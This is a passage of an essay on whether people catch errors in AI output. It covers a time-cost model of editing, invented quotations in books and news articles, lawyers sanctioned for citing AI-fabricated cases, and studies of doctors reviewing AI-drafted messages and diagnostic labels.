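John P. Nelson made the last argument in a 2023 essay, *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans*, which Scientific American reprinted. He imagined training a model on seven sentences about bears, three of which read "Bears are secretly robots". The model would be most inclined to repeat that claim because it appeared most often. To do better, models need people to write new material and to judge which answers are good. When Nelson asked ChatGPT for plots, it summarised *The Lord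 of the Rings* with only a few mistakes but badly garbled *The Left Hand of Darkness*, even though a good encyclopedia article on the novel existed. He wrote that developers would have to retrain the model extensively if medical opinion on salt changed.

Much of this is out of date now that models can search. A model can read this morning's guidance on salt without retraining, and can summarise a novel from the text itself, but someone still has to write the guidance. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the editor of Cleveland.com hired an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them. The reporters still gather the news. Nelson's argument is therefore a good one for keeping reporters, but a weaker one for checking any particular draft.

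### When editing pays

Even where supervision is necessary, a person may do better to write the text herself. Let P be the time she spends on the prompt, V the time she spends checking the draft, q the probability that it needs repair, F the time a repair takes, and H the time the whole task takes by hand. Using the model saves time on average if

P + V + qF < H

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. If prompting a model takes 5 minutes, checking its output takes 15, and there is a 40% chance of a 30-minute repair, the expected total is 5 + 15 + 12 = 32 minutes, a saving of 28 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the expected total is 67 minutes, and doing the task by hand would be faster. The break-even point is 43 minutes of checking.

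In the 67-minute case, neither a better prompt nor a much better model would help much. Even a prompt that took no time would leave 62 minutes. If the model's drafts never needed repair but she still had to check them, the total would be 55 minutes, a saving of only five. Checking time matters most here, so OpenAI's advice to give reviewers the original notes is worth following. The same calculation applies to doctors who edit drafted messages to patients.

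The inequality counts only time, which is a serious omission. An employee who skips the check finds no errors to fix, so her total falls to 5 minutes and the model appears to save 55. A fair comparison must also include the expected harm from the errors that remain.

Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues presented *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* at the 2022 AAAI conference on AI. Their formula adds up the effort of devising a prompt, applying it to each case, extracting the answer and validating it, plus a "loss" for answers that are not useful. The prompt can be reused, so the effort of devising it falls per case as the number of cases grows. The formula has no term for repairing a bad answer, which it counts as a loss.

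They then timed people on four small tasks: working out discounts, emailing a customer about an investment, proposing a recipe from given ingredients, and writing a song for a two-year-old. One group of 36 people wrote prompts for GPT-3 and judged its answers, while 34 others did the tasks by hand. Using GPT-3 took more effort on every task except the song, which showed no clear difference. The GPT-3 group also rated the model's discounts and emails as less useful than the other group rated their own. On a loss scale where 0 is best, the discounts scored 0.61 with GPT-3 and 0.31 by hand, and the emails scored 0.59 and 0.38. A third of the email prompts left out information the model needed.

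These results are weak evidence about current models, which would do all four tasks well. The tasks also took people only a few minutes, so writing even a short prompt was a large part of the total effort. When an agent does a week's work, writing the prompt is a tiny part of the effort and checking can be most of it. The paper's accounting still applies, and so does its observation that models help most with work that is hard to do but easy to describe and evaluate. A song for a toddler fits that description because a parent can judge it in one reading, but a news story full of quotations does not.

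### Quotations that survived the editing

Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth, *The Future of Truth*, came out in May 2026. Within a week, the New York Times reported that it contained invented quotations. Rosenbaum told the Times, in a report that the Miami Herald carried, that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in the research, writing and editing. The book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but Rosenbaum (2026) later acknowledged in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that 26 quotations were faulty.

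He says he and his editors caught the clumsy errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere, but missed some that read well. He believes the software altered some quotations while polishing the prose. As with the shop's 60-day promise, only the original source could show that these quotations were wrong. The new edition has a corrected quotation from the journalist Kara Swisher, which he confirmed with her by text message. The book has more than 400 citations. Checking 400 at five minutes each would take about 33 hours, a small part of the four years the book took.

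Newsrooms have published false quotations too. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site removed it in under two hours, according to MediaPost. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) apologised and said that a review of recent work had found no further problems. The site also fired a reporter, as TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* confirms. In April it published *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026), a version of its internal rules for readers. Those rules already existed when the article ran, so publishing them lets readers hold the site to its standards but adds no new check on quotations. Lawyers have had similar trouble with fabricated case citations.

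The Danish newspaper Berlingske went further in looking for other errors. After it found invented quotations and people in an article about drinking water, an outside consultant examined everything else the journalist had written that year. The consultant found no more errors from misuse of AI, only small mistakes unrelated to it in four other articles, according to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026).

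Such checks take time that some newsrooms no longer allow. Waugh (2026) reported in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one reporter using AI was producing most of the business site Quartz in October 2026, at more than 50 stories a day. An eight-hour day would leave less than ten minutes for each story, including writing the prompt and fixing the draft. That might be enough time to rewrite a press release, but it is rarely enough to call a source and confirm a statement the draft attributes to her.

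## Lawyers who sign machine-written court filings

Lawyers have a stronger reason than most people to check what a language model writes for them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A judge can penalise her if that is false. The rule is decades older than language models, and judges have applied it to model-written filings since 2023.

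### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. To avoid dismissal, Mata's lawyers needed earlier decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), described how they searched for such decisions.

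Steven Schwartz, who had practised only in state courts, did the research. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked it for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and it supplied them. Six of the decisions cited in the filing did not exist.

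One of the six invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real appeals judges and had a docket number and a law report citation, but a different case appears at the cited volume and page. It began as a wrongful death claim by a Susan Varghese and turned into a complaint by an Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Another cited itself as a precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and thought anyone who read its opening passages would have noticed.

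Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. He searched one for *Varghese*, could not find it, and told nobody. His testimony leaves unclear whether he did this before the first filing or a later one. He said he had assumed that ChatGPT could not make up a case, so he thought a case he could not find might be unpublished or hard to access. Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz could not practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases or ask about the research, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

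On 15 March 2023 Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz did not withdraw the filing. The court then searched for the cases itself, failed to find several, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca obtained an extra week by claiming to be on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. LoDuca finally signed an affidavit that attached excerpts of the invented decisions. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and got the reply that the case existed and was available on the main legal databases. Neither lawyer told the court about ChatGPT until 25 May.

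Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules already give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" in ensuring that their filings are accurate. Lawyers have always used work by junior colleagues, students and databases, and the person who signs a filing is responsible for it. Castel did not need a new rule for AI, because an invented opinion is not existing law and citing one breaks Rule 11 as any other baseless claim does.

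Most of Castel's criticism concerned what the lawyers did after the warning. Because the court had raised sanctions itself, he could impose them only if he found bad faith, and he wrote that sloppy research by Schwartz would not have been enough. He found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith by hiding his doubts, and LoDuca by signing without any inquiry. The outside lawyers who defended the firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, then noticed and corrected the mistake.

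### What Charlotin's database counts

The programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a database of such cases in April 2025. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases that spring. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

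The number of new cases has fallen through 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. The recent figures will probably grow as Charlotin finds older decisions. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, recorded 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October, and Charlotin added 150 in the next six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those 150 apparently came from earlier periods.

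Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models. A Stanford study, described in Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, provides some independent support. It found that the newest models almost never invent references.

The database includes both lawyers and people who represent themselves. The only count of lawyers alone, 239 US cases in the database on 18 February 2026, comes from a federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). The US total for everyone was 1,116 by June, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026). The dates differ, so these figures give no exact share, but lawyers are probably a minority. The same seems to be true in Britain, where a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) attributes most of this year's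 cases to people without legal qualifications, often in employment tribunals.

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, though they have less training to meet it. Daniel An, who represented himself in Delaware, told the judge he had confirmed all his citations, but some of the cases did not exist and others did not support his points, according to Morris James' *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025). She ordered him to attach a sworn statement to any later filing he prepared using AI, confirming that a human had checked every citation. In August 2025, a court in Michigan warned Paul Kimmel about error-filled citations. By November it had found dozens more fake or misrepresented cases in his filings, and it fined him, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

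Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, rather than invented cases. These errors are harder to catch. Anyone can expose an invented case in a minute by looking up its citation, but checking a quotation requires searching the text of the real opinion, and checking a paraphrase requires reading and understanding it. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents don't remove this problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, though current versions may do better. Part of the decline in Charlotin's figures could therefore be a shift toward errors that courts are less likely to notice.

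The 2,334 cases also cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. There is no comparable estimate for court filings. Stanford researchers have looked for AI-assisted text in 127,518 civil complaints, but detecting such text does not show whether a complaint states the law correctly.

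Courts and opponents are also looking harder for errors than they used to. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that before ChatGPT, judges almost never penalised lawyers for misquoting a case. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits errors that nobody noticed or that a lawyer caught before filing. Coverage is best in the US, where court records are easier to get. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) notes that Charlotin also sells an automated citation checker, which gives him an interest in the subject. His conclusion runs against that interest, since he told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

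### Decisions from 2026

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided *Fletcher v. Experian* on 18 February. A trial court had penalised the lawyer Shawn Jaffer for suing without investigating his client's claims. Heather Hersh, from the same firm, wrote a reply brief in his appeal that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. For example, it described an earlier decision as reversing a penalty that the decision had upheld. A reply brief is normally the last one in an appeal, so the other side had no scheduled chance to answer it. The court raised the errors three months later.

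Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the case summaries on the free sites she named and found none of the quotations. She admitted to using AI only when they asked her directly, and said she had used it only to organise her arguments. The judges did not believe that was all she had used it for. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid.

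The same court had earlier considered a rule requiring everyone to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It received 13 public comments, many of which called the rule unnecessary, and dropped it because lawyers already had a duty to file accurate papers. *Fletcher* gives some support to that choice. Hersh had already signed the brief, and in a previous case she had sworn that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence, so another certificate would probably have changed little.

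*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, in Delaware's Court of Chancery, involved a firm with much better safeguards. On 27 January 2026 the defendants pointed out invented citations and quotations in a brief signed by Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger. He filed a corrected version the next day. According to Will (2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. One passage still cited a 2002 case for a principle about company fiduciaries' financial interests that does not appear in that case. The correction arguably made things worse, because a false paraphrase is harder to catch than a false quotation.

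In a first letter to the court, Rollo attributed the mistake to a paralegal's review. Will replied that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check, either to a paralegal or to an AI program, and ordered Rollo and the firm to explain themselves.

Their answers showed that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo was running a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the cases himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training, but nobody made sure that Rollo did the required review before he filed. In November Will accepted the policy and training as grounds for sparing the firm and fined Rollo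 $2,500 personally, as InternetUA's *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (2026) also reported.

Lawyers from other states often have to work with local counsel, a lawyer already admitted to that court, who may do little more than file their papers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in Delaware's federal court found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in one brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

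In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated legal authority had broken Rule 11. It imposed no further sanctions on one and penalised the other four in proportion to their roles. A lawyer who joined late or played a minor part can therefore receive a smaller penalty, but is still responsible for what they signed.

### Why easy checks still fail

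A legal citation is one of the easiest kinds of model output to review. Anyone can look up the court decision, its text is fixed, and the lawyer who signs the filing is liable for misdescribing it. Opposing counsel also has a strong motive to find mistakes. A shop's customer who reads a model's false promise of a refund has no such motive, and usually has no returns policy to compare it with.

But the opposing lawyer finds errors only after the filing, at her own client's expense, and she may also be relying on a model. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it. If both sides trust similar tools, neither can dependably catch the other's errors.

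Adding reviewers within a firm helps only if each one opens the cases. If two people independently catch 80% of errors each, 4% get through (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reads only for style, as LoDuca did, 20% get through, the same as with one reviewer. A second signature can do harm if it makes the first reviewer less careful. Three people at Rollo's firm might have caught the false quotations, and each could reasonably have thought that another was responsible for checking them.

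Personal liability should give the signer a reason to do the check herself, but the fines are small. Suppose a lawyer values two hours of checking at $800 and thinks there is one chance in 50 that her brief contains an error that someone will catch. A $2,500 fine has an expected cost of $50. The check would be worth $800 to her only if being caught cost at least $40,000 in total. Lost clients and bad publicity might cost that much, and Castel took the publicity into account when he set the penalty in *Mata*. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter, so judges cannot simply raise fines to make up for the errors that go unnoticed.

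A higher chance of being caught may do more than a higher fine to make lawyers check their filings. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study in which service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Liability also works only on someone who suspects a problem. Schwartz did not think a case could be invented, so the threat of a fine gave him no reason to check for invented ones. The Fifth Circuit now explicitly rejects that excuse, but lawyers who know the risk still get caught. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised that it would not happen again, and cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, describes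 an alarming rise in lawyers' use of fictitious AI output despite the sanctions in *Mata*. Fines clearly do not stop everyone, but these examples cannot show how many lawyers now check their citations because of them.

Fines and publicity may also encourage lawyers to hide mistakes. Schwartz, LoDuca and Hersh all gave misleading answers after a court questioned their work. Judges try to counter this by treating candour as a reason for leniency. In August 2026, Choe-Groves (2026), sitting in Delaware's federal court, declined to penalise a lawyer who had filed AI arguments without reviewing them. The lawyer understood how serious this was, and the judge contrasted him with Schwartz, who had kept silent.

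### Whether lawyers are a moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents in complex systems such as Three Mile Island, where operators had to act on misleading instruments.

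The lawyers in these cases had far more control than that. Schwartz chose ChatGPT and could have left out any case he could not find. Even after filing, he had about six weeks to look up his citations before the court ordered copies. Rollo was in charge of the trial of the tool he used. Neither had to act in seconds on a faulty reading. Blaming them seems fair, because they could have prevented the errors by doing an ordinary part of their job.

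The description better fits people with less authority over the filing. A local counsel who gets a finished brief an hour before the deadline did not choose the tool and has no time to read 30 cases, though he can still refuse to sign. A paralegal may not have that option. Rollo's letter cited the paralegal's review, which shifted blame toward someone with less power over the brief, and Will was right to shift it back. Her later decision to spare the firm because of its policy and training is more debatable, since it left one person with the entire penalty. That was reasonable for a partner who led the firm's work on AI, but it would be much harsher on a junior lawyer whose workload left no time for the required review.

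Lawyers are also becoming less free to choose their tools. The law firm Steptoe notes that corporate clients now expect their lawyers to keep up with AI, and that a British legal taskforce has warned that lawyers who refuse to use it could be liable. Some lawyers encounter a model's output without seeking it out. Ravinder Dhillon, a British prosecutor, cited a nonexistent case to the High Court this year, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search. She may not have chosen to use a language model, but she could still have looked up the case before citing it.

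Elish's idea does describe what happens to the developers. Rule 11 lets a judge sanction lawyers, their firms and the parties to a case, but not the company that built the tool. Schwartz told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, but the judge still ordered him, LoDuca and their firm to pay the whole $5,000.

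## Doctors who edit or override AI output

Doctors, like lawyers, sign text that a language model has drafted. On a patient portal, a website where patients write to their clinic, the software can draft a reply for the doctor, who can check much of it against the patient's record. Other medical AI only labels a scan or a recording, and a doctor who doubts the label may have only her own eyes and ears to check it with at that moment.

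### Drafted replies to patients

Chen and colleagues published an early study of AI-drafted replies to patients in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024. Six cancer doctors answered simulated patient questions, first unaided and then by editing drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4. In about 7% of their assessments, the doctors thought a draft could cause severe harm if nobody edited it. Their edited replies were also closer to GPT-4's drafts than to their unaided replies, so the drafts seem to have influenced what they told patients as well as how they worded it.

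A year later, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors fix errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, four of which contained a deliberately planted factual mistake or potentially harmful omission. On average the doctors missed two thirds of these errors, and only one doctor fixed all four. In the same study, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

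*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address the errors properly. If both ranges describe individual drafts, seven to nine doctors sent each flawed draft unedited, and at least four others edited it but left the error in.

Researchers often measure how carefully doctors review AI output by how much they edit it. This can mislead, because a doctor can cut three sentences from a draft and still miss a wrong dose in the fourth. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were also longer than what clinicians usually write, so some of the edits may only have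 shortened them.

Biro's experiment was small, and a doctor who knows the patient might notice more errors than one who is reading a simulated message. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were flawed, and doctors may well read real drafts less closely if those are wrong less often.

AI-drafted replies to patients save too little time to leave room for much checking. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds is 7% of the response time, a reply takes just under five minutes. Opening the patient's record to confirm one prescription could easily use up the 20 seconds.

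Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with what doctors write, using 146,000 real portal conversations. They found that the drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details (Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). The team's own system, TADPOLE, reduced editing by 26%, according to Patient Care Online (2026). That reduction is useful if the drafts have become more accurate, but editing would also fall if doctors had stopped reading them.

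### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

The doctors in the portal experiment saw only four errors, too few to test whether they would notice a tool breaking down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this. The trial used a classifier that labelled recordings of heartbeats "normal" or "abnormal", not a language model. The researchers set its labels by hand so that they controlled when it was wrong.

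The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 experienced doctors. Each judged 40 recordings, played through headphones with a visual display of the sound. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

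The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI label in the last block was wrong, so participants could be right only by overriding the AI, and their catch rate was 58%. Guessing would have achieved 50%. In the first block, the AI was wrong on 10% of recordings and the participants were wrong on 19%, so a hospital using that AI would have had fewer errors without these reviewers. Even if the participants caught none of the AI's errors in that block, they must have overridden at least 9.5% of its correct labels. If they caught all of its errors, they overrode about 21% of its correct labels.

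Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's label, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is a popular remedy for anchoring because reviewers form their own opinion before comparing it with the AI's label. It did not help here. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the label first. The judge-first group's initial, unaided answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the start, but participants changed correct answers after seeing wrong labels.

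Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants in the judge-first group doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Their ratings show that they lost confidence in what they heard before they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because the researchers had told them it was 96% accurate. With 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it gives no support to the claim that judging first protects against a failing AI.

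The design has other limits. The AI got worse in the same order for everyone, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later blocks. The last block had both wrong labels and mismatched pictures, and the study can't separate their effects. Participants couldn't see the patient or consult a blood pressure reading, history or second test, and a real AI would rarely go from 90% to zero in 40 cases. Some of these differences made the task harder than clinical work, but it was easier in other ways because participants had no patients waiting and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

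### When the outcomes contradict the label

A doctor who can't judge an AI's label when she sees it might still find out later that it was wrong, because she sees which patients recover. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned at once whether that patient recovered.

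The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, it raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, with 118, it had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug from 0 to 100 for each group. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

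| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

With the effective drug, the physicians' lower rating was almost exactly right, but they still withheld the drug from 44% of patients labeled "low sensitivity". This group would therefore lose about five more recoveries per 30 patients than the other group. With the useless drug, the physicians wrongly believed both that the labels were accurate and that the drug worked.

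Physicians who followed the labels also lost evidence that could have shown the labels were wrong. A physician who gives the drug to 89% of 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show how often people recover without it. She also sees many treated patients recover, which makes the drug look effective. In the first experiment, the physicians' general attitudes to AI had no measurable effect on how they treated patients.

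Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through an online survey platform and took their word that they were doctors. They point out that trusting a classification may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease, since most doctors are trained to follow established protocols. Because every physician saw labels attributed to an AI, the experiments can't show whether labels from a human specialist would have misled them as much. An earlier version with members of the public, who were not told that the labels came from an AI, produced the same pattern.

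Experienced doctors resist wrong advice in some settings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which fluent explanations for wrong AI advice reduced other participants' accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, experience made no difference. One plausible reason is that doctors can check an explanation against what they know, but in the heart-sound trial they had only the word "abnormal." If so, how much expertise helps depends partly on what the AI displays.

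### Whether routine use erodes skill

The doctors in all these experiments had developed their skills mostly without AI. The best evidence on what happens after routine use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious tissue on the screen. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. At those rates, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in 60 more patients per 1,000.

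Bainbridge predicted this loss for operators who stop practising, and it appeared within months in experienced specialists. But Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods. The patients examined without AI after the change may have differed from those examined before it, or the doctors may have been busier. The study makes skill loss a serious possibility but does not establish its size.

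Doctors find more polyps with AI than without it, according to an analysis of 43 trials described in Knowable Magazine. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if the AI is always available. But the loss still matters for oversight, because reviewers need that skill to recognise the cases the AI gets wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors judge first might help preserve it, even though this did not improve the doctors' catch rate.

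### The case for doctors working with AI

The experiments so far concentrate on AI errors, although AI in clinical use is mostly right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, and 121 of them (86%) reported positive results. For example, AI helped resident doctors find hip fractures on X-rays and helped non-radiologist doctors read chest images in emergency departments. Doctors did especially well when the AI handled a limited step, such as highlighting a region of an image or moving urgent cases to the top of a list.

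A "positive" result in the 86% could mean a more accurate diagnosis, a faster one, or a doctor who liked the tool, so the figure is not a success rate for human oversight. Strong and colleagues warn against treating it as a pooled estimate. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions measured what happened to patients. Most of the experiments tested whether doctors do better with AI than without it. To find out whether the doctor's review improves on the AI, researchers must also test the AI alone, and only 36 of the 67 comparative studies of diagnosis reported doing so.

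The review puts drafted text in a separate category called "propose-and-verify". In 11 studies of paperwork, such as billing codes and clinical notes, a person checked and signed off what the AI had produced. Nine of the 11 had positive results, but they mostly measured whether staff found the tools useful and whether the tools fitted their routines. Few of the studies counted errors, so they do little to offset the finding that doctors missed two thirds of the errors in drafted messages.

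### An AI that checks the clinician

At some clinics in Kenya, AI checks the clinician's work rather than the other way around. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of the country's primary care because there are few doctors. At Penda Health, a private chain in and around Nairobi, an officer examines the patient and types notes, which a tool called AI Consult checks in the background using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool displays green if it detects no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. The officer can accept, adapt or ignore the advice.

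One clinician, Njeri, credits the tool with alerting her to a child's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026).

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool at 16 of the clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not.

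Once the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw figures showed more failures with the tool. The difference is probably because patients were spread unevenly between the groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

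Family doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. An earlier study by OpenAI and Penda, covering nearly 40,000 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex. But officers in the trial could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the higher ratings may partly reflect the model's wording rather than a change in care. The trial found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Most patients also recover from a fever or a sore throat whatever the notes contain, so it is hard for better notes to affect outcomes at 14 days.

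The benefit may have been lost in how officers responded to red alerts. The same panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. Officers had followed the advice at least in part in at least 484 of these, since they rejected it outright in only 232 cases overall. They often took only some of the model's mostly good advice, whereas automation bias is usually understood as accepting too much.

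Having the model check the officer's work has advantages that don't depend on this trial's results. The officer forms her own view first and keeps practising. GPT-4o checks the last patient of the day as thoroughly as the first, at a cost of about four US cents per patient. If it misses an error, the patient gets roughly the same care as without it, unless the officer has begun to rely on a green signal instead of thinking for herself. Every patient still needs a trained clinician, so the arrangement doesn't reduce the demand for her time, and median consultations lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

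Agweyu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance, and that two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had no role in the analysis. The main result showed no clear benefit, which is some reassurance that these interests did not shape the analysis.

### What a doctor adds to a more accurate AI

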